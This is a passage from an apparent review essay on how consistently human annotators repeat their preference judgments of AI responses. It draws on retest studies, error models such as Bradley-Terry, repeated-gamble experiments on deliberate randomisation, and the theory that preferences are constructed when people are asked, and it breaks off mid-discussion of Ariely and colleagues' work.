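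Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) found that most people in an online panel could not remember their answers after four months, and judged the risk of bias from memory to be low. But they also found that people remembered extreme answers better. *Memory Effects* (Rettig, Höhne and Blom, 2022) found the same within a single survey. Annotators may likewise remember calling a response "much better" more easily than calling it "slightly better", so memory could partly explain why strong preferences are more stable.

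Two annotation studies compared different gaps between rounds of annotation. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) had annotators link Chinese characters to the English words that translate them, then repeat the task later. Agreement between an annotator's two sets of links was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. Disagreement roughly tripled between one week and one month, even though detailed rules left little room for personal preference. The drop between one and two weeks may be chance, however. Two files that the researchers used to compare annotators contained only 105 and 186 links, and in files of that size the drop would be one or two links.

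Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were, from −4 to 4, and rate them again a few minutes to a few days later. The second rating differed 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps. Few people change their minds about the tone of a word within days, so fading memory of the first rating is a more likely reason. But workers who come back days later may differ from those who finish in one sitting. Assigning the gaps at random would rule this out.

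### Separating random error from real change

Jorgensen objects that a retest correlation measures reliability only if preferences stay stable between the two rounds. Otherwise it mixes random error with real change. If the errors in the two rounds are independent,

$$r_{12} = \rho \, s_{12}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two rounds of answers, $\rho$ is the reliability of a single answer, and $s_{12}$ is the correlation between people's actual preferences on the two dates. A retest correlation of 0.60 could come from answers with a reliability of 0.60 and no change in preferences. It could equally come from a reliability of 0.75 and a stability of 0.80.

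A third round can separate the two. Suppose reliability is the same in every round, and each change in preferences depends only on where people stood in the round before. Then $r_{13} = \rho \, s_{12} s_{23}$, and so

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12} \, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.48, reliability is (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.48 = 0.75. If the first and third rounds also correlate at 0.60, reliability is 0.60 and preferences have not changed.

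Jorgensen's own solution needs only one survey. Each respondent answers at least four questions about the same good, each at a different price and in random order, and the researcher calculates how closely the answers hang together:

$$\rho_c = \frac{(\sum \lambda_i)^2}{(\sum \lambda_i)^2 + \sum \delta_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer to question $i$ depends on the underlying preference, and $\delta_i$ is the error variance of that answer. In Jorgensen's simulated example, six questions with reliabilities from 0.30 to 0.95 had a combined reliability of 0.90.

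Measuring reliability within a single survey avoids problems with memory over weeks and with people who don't return. But it counts anything that lasts through the survey, such as a passing mood, as part of the preference. Respondents can also use logic to make their answers consistent, since someone who has just agreed to pay 50 francs can see that they should agree to 30. A high reliability estimate is therefore no evidence that people would give the same answers next month.

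### Can the first round change the second?

Even if nobody's circumstances change, the first round can influence the second. Researchers call this carry-over. It is easy to confuse with lasting differences between people, as a simple model of the second answer shows:

$$w_{i2} = m_i + \gamma w_{i1} + e_{i2}$$

Person $i$'s second answer $w_{i2}$ depends on their lasting preference $m_i$, on their first answer $w_{i1}$ if there is carry-over ($\gamma$ is not zero), and on an error $e_{i2}$. The two answers will correlate even if $\gamma$ is zero, because $m_i$ also affects the first one. McConnell, Strand and Valdés (1998), in *Testing Temporal Reliability and Carry-over Effect*, allowed for both influences in a model of sport fishing and concluded that differences in preferences caused the correlation. This result is reassuring for retests of valuation surveys, but annotators who see the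 same pair again within an hour may be more prone to carry-over.

The first round can also give people practice. In *Constructed preference stability*, Brouwer (2012) asked Dutch households whether they would pay a stated amount for nature reserves in the North Sea, and asked some of them about a second amount. Two weeks later, preferences were more stable among those who had answered at two prices. A retest may therefore overstate how stable preferences are in people who answer only once.

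Mørkbak and Olsen tried to keep participants in their apple experiment from relying on memory. They put the choices near the end of a 127-question survey and told participants only that the second survey would closely resemble the first. Afterwards they asked participants whether they thought they had changed their choices. Those who said no had repeated 90% of their choices, and those who said yes had repeated 83%. Mørkbak and Olsen take this as a sign that carry-over was limited, but only two people said yes. Participants had also taken apples home after the first round, so some may have discovered that they disliked the ones they chose.

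Annotation can change people's standards. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after their main annotation work to measure how they developed. In an ordinary project, this change would look like inconsistency. Project managers can check for it by randomly assigning new pairs of responses to different weeks. If annotators choose the longer response in 60% of new pairs in the first week and 50% in the fourth, their standards have probably shifted.

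### Which items to repeat, and how to show them

A random sample of items gives an agreement rate that applies to the whole dataset. *Consistency is Key* instead repeated texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so its 74% probably understates self-agreement on ordinary texts. Difficulty can matter a great deal. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad split their workers' ratings into two random halves, the average scores from the halves correlated at 0.95 across all 3,207 terms. For 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was only 0.17. (Part of the drop comes from the narrower range of scores among these phrases.)

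Researchers who want to study hard items can repeat more of them, as long as they weight the results. Suppose 10% of pairs are close, and annotators make the same choice again on 60% of these and 85% of the rest. Self-agreement for the whole dataset is then 82.5%. If half the repeated pairs are close, the raw rate is 72.5%, but weighting the two groups by their share of the dataset gives 82.5%.

Choosing repeats based on the annotator's own first labels is risky. If a project repeats only the pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, they will include unusually many slips. The second labels will then move towards the majority, and the annotator will seem to have improved even if nothing has changed.

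Rare labels need extra repeats, and researchers can use other annotators' labels to choose which items to repeat. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) repeated 90 video clip descriptions that annotators had checked for 24 kinds of error. Only eight kinds in Italian and two in German came up often enough for the study to report kappa. In Italian, kappa ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for phrasing borrowed from English, so a single overall figure would have hidden large differences.

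An annotator who always clicks on the left response will look perfectly consistent if the two responses stay in the same order, but will have zero self-agreement if the order is reversed. For preference labels, reversing a random half of the repeats is more informative than reversing all of them, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did. If agreement is 75% when the order stays the same and 65% when it changes, position has affected some of the choices.

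Annotators shouldn't see their earlier labels, since people tend to leave existing labels in place, as the translation annotators did with planted errors.

Both rounds should offer a tie option, and the results should distinguish a switch to the other response from a move to or from a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't make this distinction in its 68% figure. The retest should also include pairs that annotators first called a tie, because otherwise nobody can tell whether ties are stable.

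Trick items cannot replace repeats. The annotators in the homogeneity study also rated pairs of identical responses, and gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but not that they would rate close pairs consistently.

Some people will not return for the retest. In *Consistency is Key*, only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task completed both rounds of all four tasks. Repeating a few questions early in the study would show whether the people who dropped out were less consistent.

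### Is it better to add occasions, items or annotators?

By splitting the variation in scores among people, items, occasions and their interactions, a generalizability analysis lets researchers predict how reliable a different design would be. Suppose annotators score how much they prefer the shorter of two responses, from −50 to 50, and the variance of their scores is 100:

| Source | Variance | What it means here |
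|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | Some people generally prefer shorter responses |
| Item | 30 | In some pairs, most people prefer the shorter response |
| Person × item | 20 | A person has a lasting view of a particular pair |
| Person × occasion | 5 | Someone in a hurry favours short responses that day |
| Everything else | 35 | Slips and passing considerations |

To keep the example simple, there are no shifts that everyone shares on a given occasion. If the same people score all the pairs, the reliability of a pair's average score from $n_p$ people on $n_o$ occasions is

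$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{person × item}}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{else}}}{n_p n_o}}$$

With four people and one occasion, this is 30 / (30 + 5 + 8.75) = 0.69. The table gives the results for other designs and purposes.

| Design | One person's view of one pair | A pair's average score | A person's general taste for short responses |
|---|---|---|---|
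| One judgment | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Same person and pair, four occasions | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Four people, same pair, one occasion | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Same person, four pairs, one occasion | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The best use of extra labels therefore depends on what researchers want to measure. Adding annotators helps most for estimating the average score, adding items for estimating a person's general taste, and repeating the question on more occasions for estimating one person's view of one pair.

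Spreading the judgments over several sessions can also improve reliability. If someone judges 20 pairs in one session, the reliability of their general taste is 0.56, because that day's mood affects all 20 judgments. If they judge five different pairs in each of four sessions, the reliability is 0.71.

When each person judges each pair only once, researchers can measure only the total of 55, not the 20 for lasting views and the 35 for everything else separately. The average score from four people has a reliability of 0.69 however the 55 divides. But the average from asking one person four times would have a reliability of 0.35 if the 55 were all lasting disagreement and 0.69 if it were all momentary.

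The same limitation affects *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay*, which found a substantial interaction between participants and time. If each participant stated one amount per interview, this interaction also includes random error. Two or more amounts per interview would have let the researchers separate the interaction from the error.

The earlier example of willingness to pay and income used a special case of the formula for how unreliable answers weaken a correlation. If both measures contain independent errors, the full formula is

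$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose a taste for short responses has a true correlation of 0.50 with how often people use chatbots, and the measure of use has a reliability of 0.90. With one judgment per person, the observed correlation would be about 0.18. With 20 pairs over four sessions, it would be 0.40.

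Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but they need an accurate reliability estimate. In the example with three rounds, neighbouring rounds correlated at 0.60 although the reliability was 0.75. Using 0.60 would make the corrected correlation 12% too high. If people remember their earlier answers, their answers look more reliable than they are, and the correction is too small.

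### How many people and repeats?

James recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure. The interval given earlier for the 68% agreement in the three-day memory study comes from the usual formula:

$$0.68 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{75}} = 0.68 \pm 0.106$$

or roughly 57% to 79%. Because only ten people supplied the 75 comparisons, the real variance is probably larger, by a factor of

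$$1 + (m - 1)c$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons per person and $c$ is the correlation between one person's results on different comparisons. In the German wind-power study, 20% of people repeated all five choices and 6% repeated none, which is roughly what a $c$ of 0.2 would produce. With 7.5 comparisons per person, the factor is then 2.3. The 75 comparisons are worth about 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 52% to 84%.

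Adding people narrows the margin of error much more than adding repeats per person. With the same $c$, 50 people who each repeat eight comparisons give a margin of about 7 points either way. Doubling the repeats to 16 each only reduces it to 6.5 points, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 5. This fits the guidance cited in *Test-retest reliability of Common Mental Disorders Questionnaire (CMDQ)* that about 100 participants is optimal for a retest and 50 is acceptable.

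The method for calculating uncertainty should match the claim. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* redrew its texts at random 10,000 times to see how much the results varied. This measures the uncertainty from the choice of texts, but a claim about annotators in general would also require redrawing the annotators.

### A minimal protocol

Take a project in which 40 annotators label 500 pairs each, for 20,000 labels in total. It could add a retest as follows:

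1. Before labelling starts, draw 20 of each annotator's pairs at random.
2. Bring ten of them back after three days and the other ten after four weeks, choosing at random which pairs get which gap.
3. Mix the repeats with new pairs, hide the first labels, and reverse the order of the responses in half of them. Keep the instructions and the tie option the same throughout.
4. After the last repeats, ask annotators which pairs they recognised and whether their standards have changed.
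5. Publish the full table of first and second labels for each gap, the number of people who dropped out, and confidence intervals that allow for differences between annotators.

This adds 800 labels, or 4%. If agreement is near 68%, the margin of error is about 3 points for these 40 annotators and 7 points for annotators in general. The project could also detect a difference of about 6 points or more between the two gaps. If several people already label each pair, dropping one label from each of 800 pairs would offset the added labels.

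A small project has to devote a larger share of its labeling to repeats. With ten annotators and 2,000 labels, having each annotator repeat 20 items would add 10% to the labeling. The margin of error would be about 6 points for those ten people but 14 points for annotators in general, so the project could check its own labels but conclude little about other annotators' labels.

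## What pattern would error leave, and what pattern would indifference leave?

A retest measures how often people repeat their answers, for example 68% of the time. What we can infer about their preferences from this rate depends on how their errors arise, which economists and psychologists have modeled in several ways.

### Models of error

In the simplest model of error, everyone has a constant chance of a slip. An annotator who prefers response A might click on B one time in ten, whether A is far better or only slightly better.

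A more common model puts the error in the comparison of values. A person picks A over B if

$$u_A - u_B + \varepsilon > 0$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are what the options are worth to them and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. The error changes the choice only if it outweighs the gap in value, so mistakes are common between close options and rare between distant ones. If $\varepsilon$ has a logistic distribution, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Psychologists get a similar pattern from the drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps adding up noisy signals about which option is better and chooses once the total passes a threshold. Close options then take longer as well as producing more mistakes.

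The valuation itself may also vary. Someone who cares about brevity on Monday and detail on Thursday can pick a different response each day without making a mistake. Economists call this random utility, although they use the same name for models that add an error to fixed values. The two kinds of model can predict the same choices for a single pair, but they differ when one option is better by every standard the person might apply. If only the standards vary, the person will always choose that option, even if its advantage is tiny, whereas errors in the comparison should lead to many mistakes when the advantage is that small.

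Retest agreement follows from the chance $p$ of choosing A. If the two answers are independent, a person chooses A twice with probability $p^2$ and B twice with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

$$P(\text{same answer}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The table applies this to the Bradley-Terry model and to a constant 10% chance of a slip. It assumes that people with no preference pick at random.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better response (Bradley-Terry) | Same answer twice (Bradley-Terry) | Same answer twice (constant slip) |
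|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 82% |

Two judgments of the same pair agree less often than a single judgment picks the better response, because either judgment can be wrong. If the gap between responses were the same for every pair, 68% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.4.

But pairs differ, and the same 68% could come from a dataset in which people have no preference on 64% of pairs and always make the same choice on the rest (0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.68). Most of the labels in that dataset would give no information about which response is better.

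The formula also fails if memory or a lasting mood links the two answers. If people's standards shift from day to day, their answers should match more often within a session than across weeks.

### Repeated choices between gambles

Gambles are useful for testing these models because researchers can state the prizes and odds exactly, pay real money and estimate how close two options are in value to each person.

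Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes an early experiment that Mosteller and Nogee ran at Harvard in 1949. Ten students and five National Guardsmen saw a poker hand made of five dice numbers and decided whether to bet 5 cents that they could roll a better one. They knew the odds, and the prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. Each person faced the same bets repeatedly.

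Mosteller and Nogee treated a person as indifferent at the prize for which they accepted a bet half the time. Suppose someone can stake 5 cents on a one-in-three chance of beating a hand, and accepts half the time when the prize is 12 cents. Winning 12 cents must then matter twice as much to them as losing 5 cents, because they are twice as likely to lose. This method equates indifference with a zero gap by definition, so the experiment couldn't test whether they are the same.

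In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, Camerer (1989) gave business students a questionnaire in which one pair of gambles appeared twice. Of 348 students, 31.6% reversed their choice, which Camerer calls "distressingly close" to the 50% that random answers would produce. By the formula above, however, a rate this high can also come from students with clear preferences. If each chose their preferred gamble 80% of the time, they would reverse 32% of their choices. Students who played one of their gambles for real money were no more consistent than those who didn't.

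Students reversed their choices more often when more pairs came between the original and its repeat. The reversal rate was 13% (four of 30 students) when the repeat came straight after the original and, by calculation from Camerer's figures, about 28% with one to three pairs in between and 35% with more. Camerer suggests that memory explains this. If so, the 35% rate is the best guide to how variable the students' choices were.

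Other experiments found similar inconsistency. Camerer cites a reversal rate of 26.5% from Starmer and Sugden. Hey and Orme (1994) found that people changed their choices between gambles, and treated the changes as noise around stable preferences.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, compared easy and hard choices. They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of gambles, three times each, with other pairs in between. Six pairs were easy. In three of these, one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever the dice showed, and in the other three, one was clearly better. The remaining four pairs were hard. One hard pair set an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a safer gamble that paid between 32 and 56. Each token was worth 5 cents, and the researchers paid for one randomly drawn decision.

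Overall, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, but this overstates how erratic they were because they had many chances to change. On any one hard question, between 39% and 51% of them varied their answer. When a student's three answers aren't all the same, two of the three pairs differ, so the average of 46% corresponds to a reversal rate of about 30%, close to Camerer's.

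On the six other questions, between 0% and 6% of students varied their answers. If slips caused all of those changes, students slipped on about 0.6% of answers. A constant slip rate therefore can't explain the inconsistency on the hard questions, at least among students choosing for money in a laboratory. Annotators who work quickly for hours may slip more often.

### Is closeness in value enough to explain it?

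A gamble's expected utility is the average value of its prizes to the person, weighted by their probabilities. Agranov and Ortoleva found that the difference in expected utility between the options predicted little about inconsistency once they knew whether a question was hard. They concluded that their results don't fit models in which inconsistency depends on how close the options are in value.

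Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, object that the two gambles were also closer in value in the hard questions. Their average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and at least 15 in the easy ones, so a statistical model that includes both the "hard" label and the difference in value can't easily separate their effects.

They therefore ran an experiment with 103 participants in Zurich that added 30 pairs between these extremes. Participants chose four times from each of 37 pairs, and the researchers estimated their attitudes to risk from their choices in 20 other pairs. Participants varied their answers in 50% of cases for the hard pairs, 16% for the new pairs and 1.5% for the easy pairs. They were less consistent when the two options in a pair were closer in estimated value. About 90% of repeated answers matched across all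 37 pairs, compared with somewhere between 66% and 75% for the hard pairs.

For the seven pairs taken from the earlier experiment, estimated distance in value explained only 8% of the variation in consistency. Adding labels for hard pairs and for pairs with a dominant gamble raised this to 25%. The labels may help because the value estimates are imprecise, but they may also capture something besides distance.

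Dominance is the clearest exception. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered a choice of 98 or 103 tokens, both for certain, and no student ever varied their answer. In the hard question about 10 or 90 tokens, the average payouts differed by about the same amount (5.5 tokens), yet 45% of students varied theirs. A risk-averse student might have valued those two gambles more equally than their averages suggest. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that people were very consistent when one gamble dominated, even though the difference in estimated utility was small. They consider this a problem for models that add an error to each option's value. They point out that models with varying tastes handle it better, since more money is better whatever a person's attitude to risk.

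The Bradley-Terry model has the same difficulty. If two responses are identical except that one has a wrong date, annotators may choose the correct one almost every time. The model can fit this consistency only with a large score gap, even if the annotators consider the error minor.

### Indifferent people can be perfectly consistent

In an error model, indifference means there is no gap in value between the two responses, so people repeat half their choices. But an indifferent person makes no error by choosing either response, and how often they repeat a choice depends on how they break ties. Someone who always clicks on the left will repeat every choice if the order stays the same, while someone who remembers the pair and picks the other response for variety will repeat none. If the form offers a tie option, both might choose it every time and be perfectly consistent.

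Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as the main explanation for their results, partly because exact equality between two gambles should be rare. Their data partly support this. If every student had been indifferent on the hard questions and picked at random, 75% would have varied their answers over three repetitions, but only 39% to 51% did.

The argument that indifference is rare is weaker for annotation, because two responses can easily be equally good for a user's purpose. People in the memory study often judged responses "about the same".

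Incomparability can look like indifference. A person who finds two options incomparable ranks neither above the other, but doesn't value them equally. Philosophers distinguish the two with a small-improvement test, which checks whether making one option slightly better settles the choice.

Suppose a user asks how to tell an employer about a serious illness. Response A explains the user's legal rights precisely but coldly. Response B is warm and suggests good wording but is vague about the law. An annotator can't rank them. Researchers then add the phone number of a free advice line to A, and the annotator prefers this new version, A+, to A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. If the annotator still can't choose between A+ and B, A and B weren't equal.

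A simple scoring scheme shows how this can happen:

| Response | Legal help | Warmth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 12.5 |

An annotator who adds the scores is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to both. Another annotator may have no fixed way to weigh legal help against warmth, and so may rank one response above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. This annotator prefers A+ to A but can't rank A+ against B.

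The test is harder to apply when choices are noisy and the form has no option for "can't compare". If the advice line adds 0.5 to A's Bradley-Terry score, an annotator who was indifferent between A and B will choose A+ over B 62% of the time and give the same answer when asked again 53% of the time. That repeat rate is close to the 50% expected of someone who finds the responses incomparable and picks at random. The share choosing A+ is more informative, but researchers would need about 130 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of telling 62% from 50%.

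Researchers also can't simply measure the size of the improvement by asking people to compare A+ with A. If people chose A+ 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of 3 and predict that A+ would also beat B 95% of the time. A much lower rate against B could mean that A and B are incomparable. But people may also make fewer errors when two responses are nearly identical, as they did with 98 and 103 tokens, so the true gap may be much smaller than 3.

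Some economists have argued that incomparability could explain why people change their choices between gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that it can't by itself explain why people become more consistent as the gap in value between the gambles grows. Incomparability could explain this if it were more common between options of similar value, which is plausible, since a large enough advantage on one attribute should outweigh a small disadvantage on another.

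### Do some people vary their answers on purpose?

In another part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva told the same students that each question would appear three times in a row. This should have removed inconsistency due to forgetting or a change of mood, but 71% of the students still gave different answers to the same question at least once. On the four hard questions, the average share who varied their answers fell only from 46% to 41%.

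Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that many of these students chose to randomise. The students' explanations support this. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who varied their answers. Of these students, 41 said they did so deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify, six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. In the earlier part of the experiment, 29% of all the students had also paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

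Hedging was possible because the researchers paid for one randomly drawn decision. A student who chose gamble A once and gamble B twice had in effect chosen a one-in-three chance of A. Under expected utility theory, such a mixture can't be better than both gambles, because its value is an average of theirs. But a mixture can be better than both for someone who is unsure how to value the gambles and judges each option by its worst rating. Suppose A scores 10 by one standard and 2 by another, while B scores 2 and 10. Both have a worst rating of 2, but a 50-50 mixture scores 6 by either standard.

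The changes were also more concentrated in certain students when the repeats were announced. If students had varied their answers independently on each hard question, 88% would have done so at least once, but only 70% did. With scattered repeats, the expected figure was 91% and the actual figure was 90%. This fits the idea that some people hedge and others don't, although some people may just be noisier.

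People also vary their answers to announced repeats when the choice doesn't involve gambling. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 47 students to choose three times between $12 now plus $10 in two weeks and $3 now plus $22 in two weeks, and 34% varied their answers. Among 57 students who chose between an equal split of money and a larger but unequal one, 42% varied their answers.

The conclusion that people randomised on purpose assumes that neither their tastes nor their information changes between consecutive repeats, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. They point out that students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds each time after that, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people also get faster as they become familiar with a question, and that each answer could still involve a fresh error. They add that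 announcing the repeats may have suggested to students that the researchers expected their answers to vary.

The Zurich experiment tested whether people's inconsistent choices match the mixtures they say they want. After the repeated choices, participants could choose a mixture by picking an urn with zero to four balls for each gamble. They chose a mixture in 945 of 3,811 cases, but their four earlier choices had matched its exact proportions in only 15% of those 945.

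An exact match is a strict requirement, because someone who wants an even mixture and mentally tosses a coin each time will choose each gamble exactly twice only 37.5% of the time. If all the participants who wanted mixtures had randomised in this way, about 41% of cases would have matched, but only 15% did. In 61% of the cases where people wanted a mixture, they had made the same choice all four times. But nobody had told the participants that questions would repeat, so the result is better evidence about ordinary retests than about the students who knew that a question was coming back.

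People who want a mixture of the options tend to be less consistent when a choice is repeated. *Revealing a preference for mixtures* (Feldman and Rehbeck, 2022) found a positive correlation between choosing mixtures and varying one's answers to repeated choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute that correlation mostly to people who did neither. In their own data, people wanted a mixture in 51% of the cases where their answers had varied and 19% of those where they hadn't. How close the options were in value could explain some of this association, since it predicted both behaviours.

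In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to bring gambles closer in value by halving all the prizes. The share of choices that participants left to a free coin toss rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. Halving the prizes also gave people less reason to think carefully, so the rise may not be due to closeness alone.

Coin tosses were also uncommon in a further experiment with 221 people, who chose the coin 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost 10 to 50 pence. Of the 198 who noticed the repeated questions, 167 said they had tried to be consistent, and only ten people mentioned hedging or something like it. Deliberate variation thus seems much rarer when nobody announces the repeats.

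Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (*Beyond Noise*, 2025) repeated the comparison between scattered and consecutive questions with 109 students in Rome and different gambles. For hard pairs, students varied their choices in 38.4% of cases when the repeats were scattered and 27.1% when they were consecutive. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign of inattention or forgetting, and much of the remaining variation as deliberate.

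But there were four scattered repeats and only three consecutive ones, so students had more chances to vary their scattered answers. If 27.1% of students vary over three answers, about 32% to 35% would vary over four with no change in behaviour. Roughly half of the fall could therefore come from the different number of repeats. The remaining variation is deliberate only if students' consecutive answers contained no fresh errors, an assumption Agranov and Ortoleva also had to make.

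Hedging also can't explain every case of deliberate variation. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen (2023), in *Stable Randomisation*, showed people 20 copies of the same choice at once. Some people mixed their answers in every kind of task, even when one option was certain to be better. Sometimes choosing the worse option doesn't protect against a bad outcome, so these people may have misunderstood the task or followed a habit of spreading their choices.

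Annotators usually have no financial reason to hedge, because their pay doesn't depend on a randomly drawn label. But if they recognise a repeated pair of good responses, they could still switch their choice because it seems fairer to give each some credit. An unannounced retest would record this as inconsistency, so researchers should also ask afterwards whether annotators changed any answers on purpose.

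## Are inconsistent answers a sign that preferences are constructed when people are asked?

The models of error assume that a person already has values. Since the 1970s, many psychologists have argued that people often have no such values until they are asked.

In a review titled *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that when options are complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, surgery or the environment, people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". They may start from a number in the question and adjust it, look only at the attribute that seems most important, or ignore small differences. Slovic takes this picture of an "adaptive decision maker" from the psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in a book also titled *The Construction of Preference*, add that people use whatever cues are available,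 even misleading ones.

The main evidence that preferences are constructed when people are asked comes from asking about the same options in different ways, not from retests. Slovic describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino with chips worth 25 cents. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the big prize. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the other one.

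Random error could still explain this even split if respondents were purely guessing, but it can't explain the answers to a question about road safety. Respondents compared two programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their values implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Errors that are equally likely in both directions can pull a majority towards 50%, but they can't turn a tiny minority into a large majority.

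Still, people may have had a ranking all along and reported it with a bias when using one of the methods. Many of those who reversed their preferences between bets had priced the riskier bet above the amount of cash they would have chosen over it. This could be a bias in pricing, although Slovic doesn't assume that choices are closer to a true preference. Reversals like these show that at least one method distorts people's answers or helps create them.

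### Answers without attitudes

Survey researchers reached a similar view by asking people the same questions again. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers about several political issues correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Converse suggested that many respondents had no opinion and answered almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

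John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a less pessimistic explanation. People hold many considerations about an issue, some favoring each side, and answer from the few that come to mind. For an annotator comparing two responses, these considerations might include the clarity of one and the warmth of the other.

A simple version of this model can be used to calculate how often an annotator would repeat a choice. Suppose an annotator draws considerations at random, with replacement, and chooses the response that most of them favour. The draws on the two occasions are independent.

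| Considerations favouring A | Number that come to mind | Chance of choosing A | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 or 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 5 | 94% | 89% |

Someone with a non-attitude would repeat their answer to a two-option question 50% of the time if they answered at random, but someone who works out each answer afresh from considerations could repeat it at almost any rate between 50% and 100%.

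Whether this person has a preference beforehand is partly a matter of definition. If four in five of their considerations favour A, they have a lasting tendency to choose A, although they may never have compared the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on, but they object to treating non-attitudes the same way.

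### From a changed answer to a constructed preference

The argument from inconsistency to construction can be set out in five steps:

1. A person who already prefers one response will choose it every time, unless their preference changes.
2. An annotator chose A on Monday and B on Thursday, and their preference didn't change in between.
3. So the annotator had no preference between A and B before being asked.
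4. A person without a preference has to construct one in order to answer.
5. So the annotator constructed a preference.

The argument that inconsistent answers show preferences are constructed assumes that people report their preferences without error. But an annotator who prefers A may misread B or click the wrong button. Assuming only that people usually choose what they prefer does not fix the argument, because a single changed answer would then no longer rule out a preference.

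An annotator who prefers neither response may still have a settled view. They may have decided long ago that two such responses are equally good, and pick one only because the form requires it. They may also find the responses incomparable. And people can answer without constructing a preference, since someone with a non-attitude may click on A without ever preferring it.

A changed answer may therefore barely affect the probability that the preference was constructed. Suppose error, indifference and construction seem equally likely for a pair, and that answers change 32% of the time under error, 50% under indifference and 40% under construction. After a changed answer, the probabilities become 26% for error, 41% for indifference and 33% for construction, which is about as likely as it was before the retest.

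Ghafouri and colleagues infer the causes of inconsistency in the 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored the same reply to the same message very differently. They classify 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

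That is plausible, but careless scoring would also produce inconsistent answers. Scores differed by an average of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences, so the size of the difference barely separates the two main groups. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by content. They count a case as a non-attitude if the exchange gives no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting, and as a constructed preference if there are several reasonable ways to judge it. They report that content strongly predicted the classification, but this follows largely from how they defined the categories.

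They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, since these persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But those annotators could still make errors on close pairs.

### Constructed answers can be orderly

Consistent answers are not safe evidence that a preference existed beforehand, either. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy a product on the basis of either answer.

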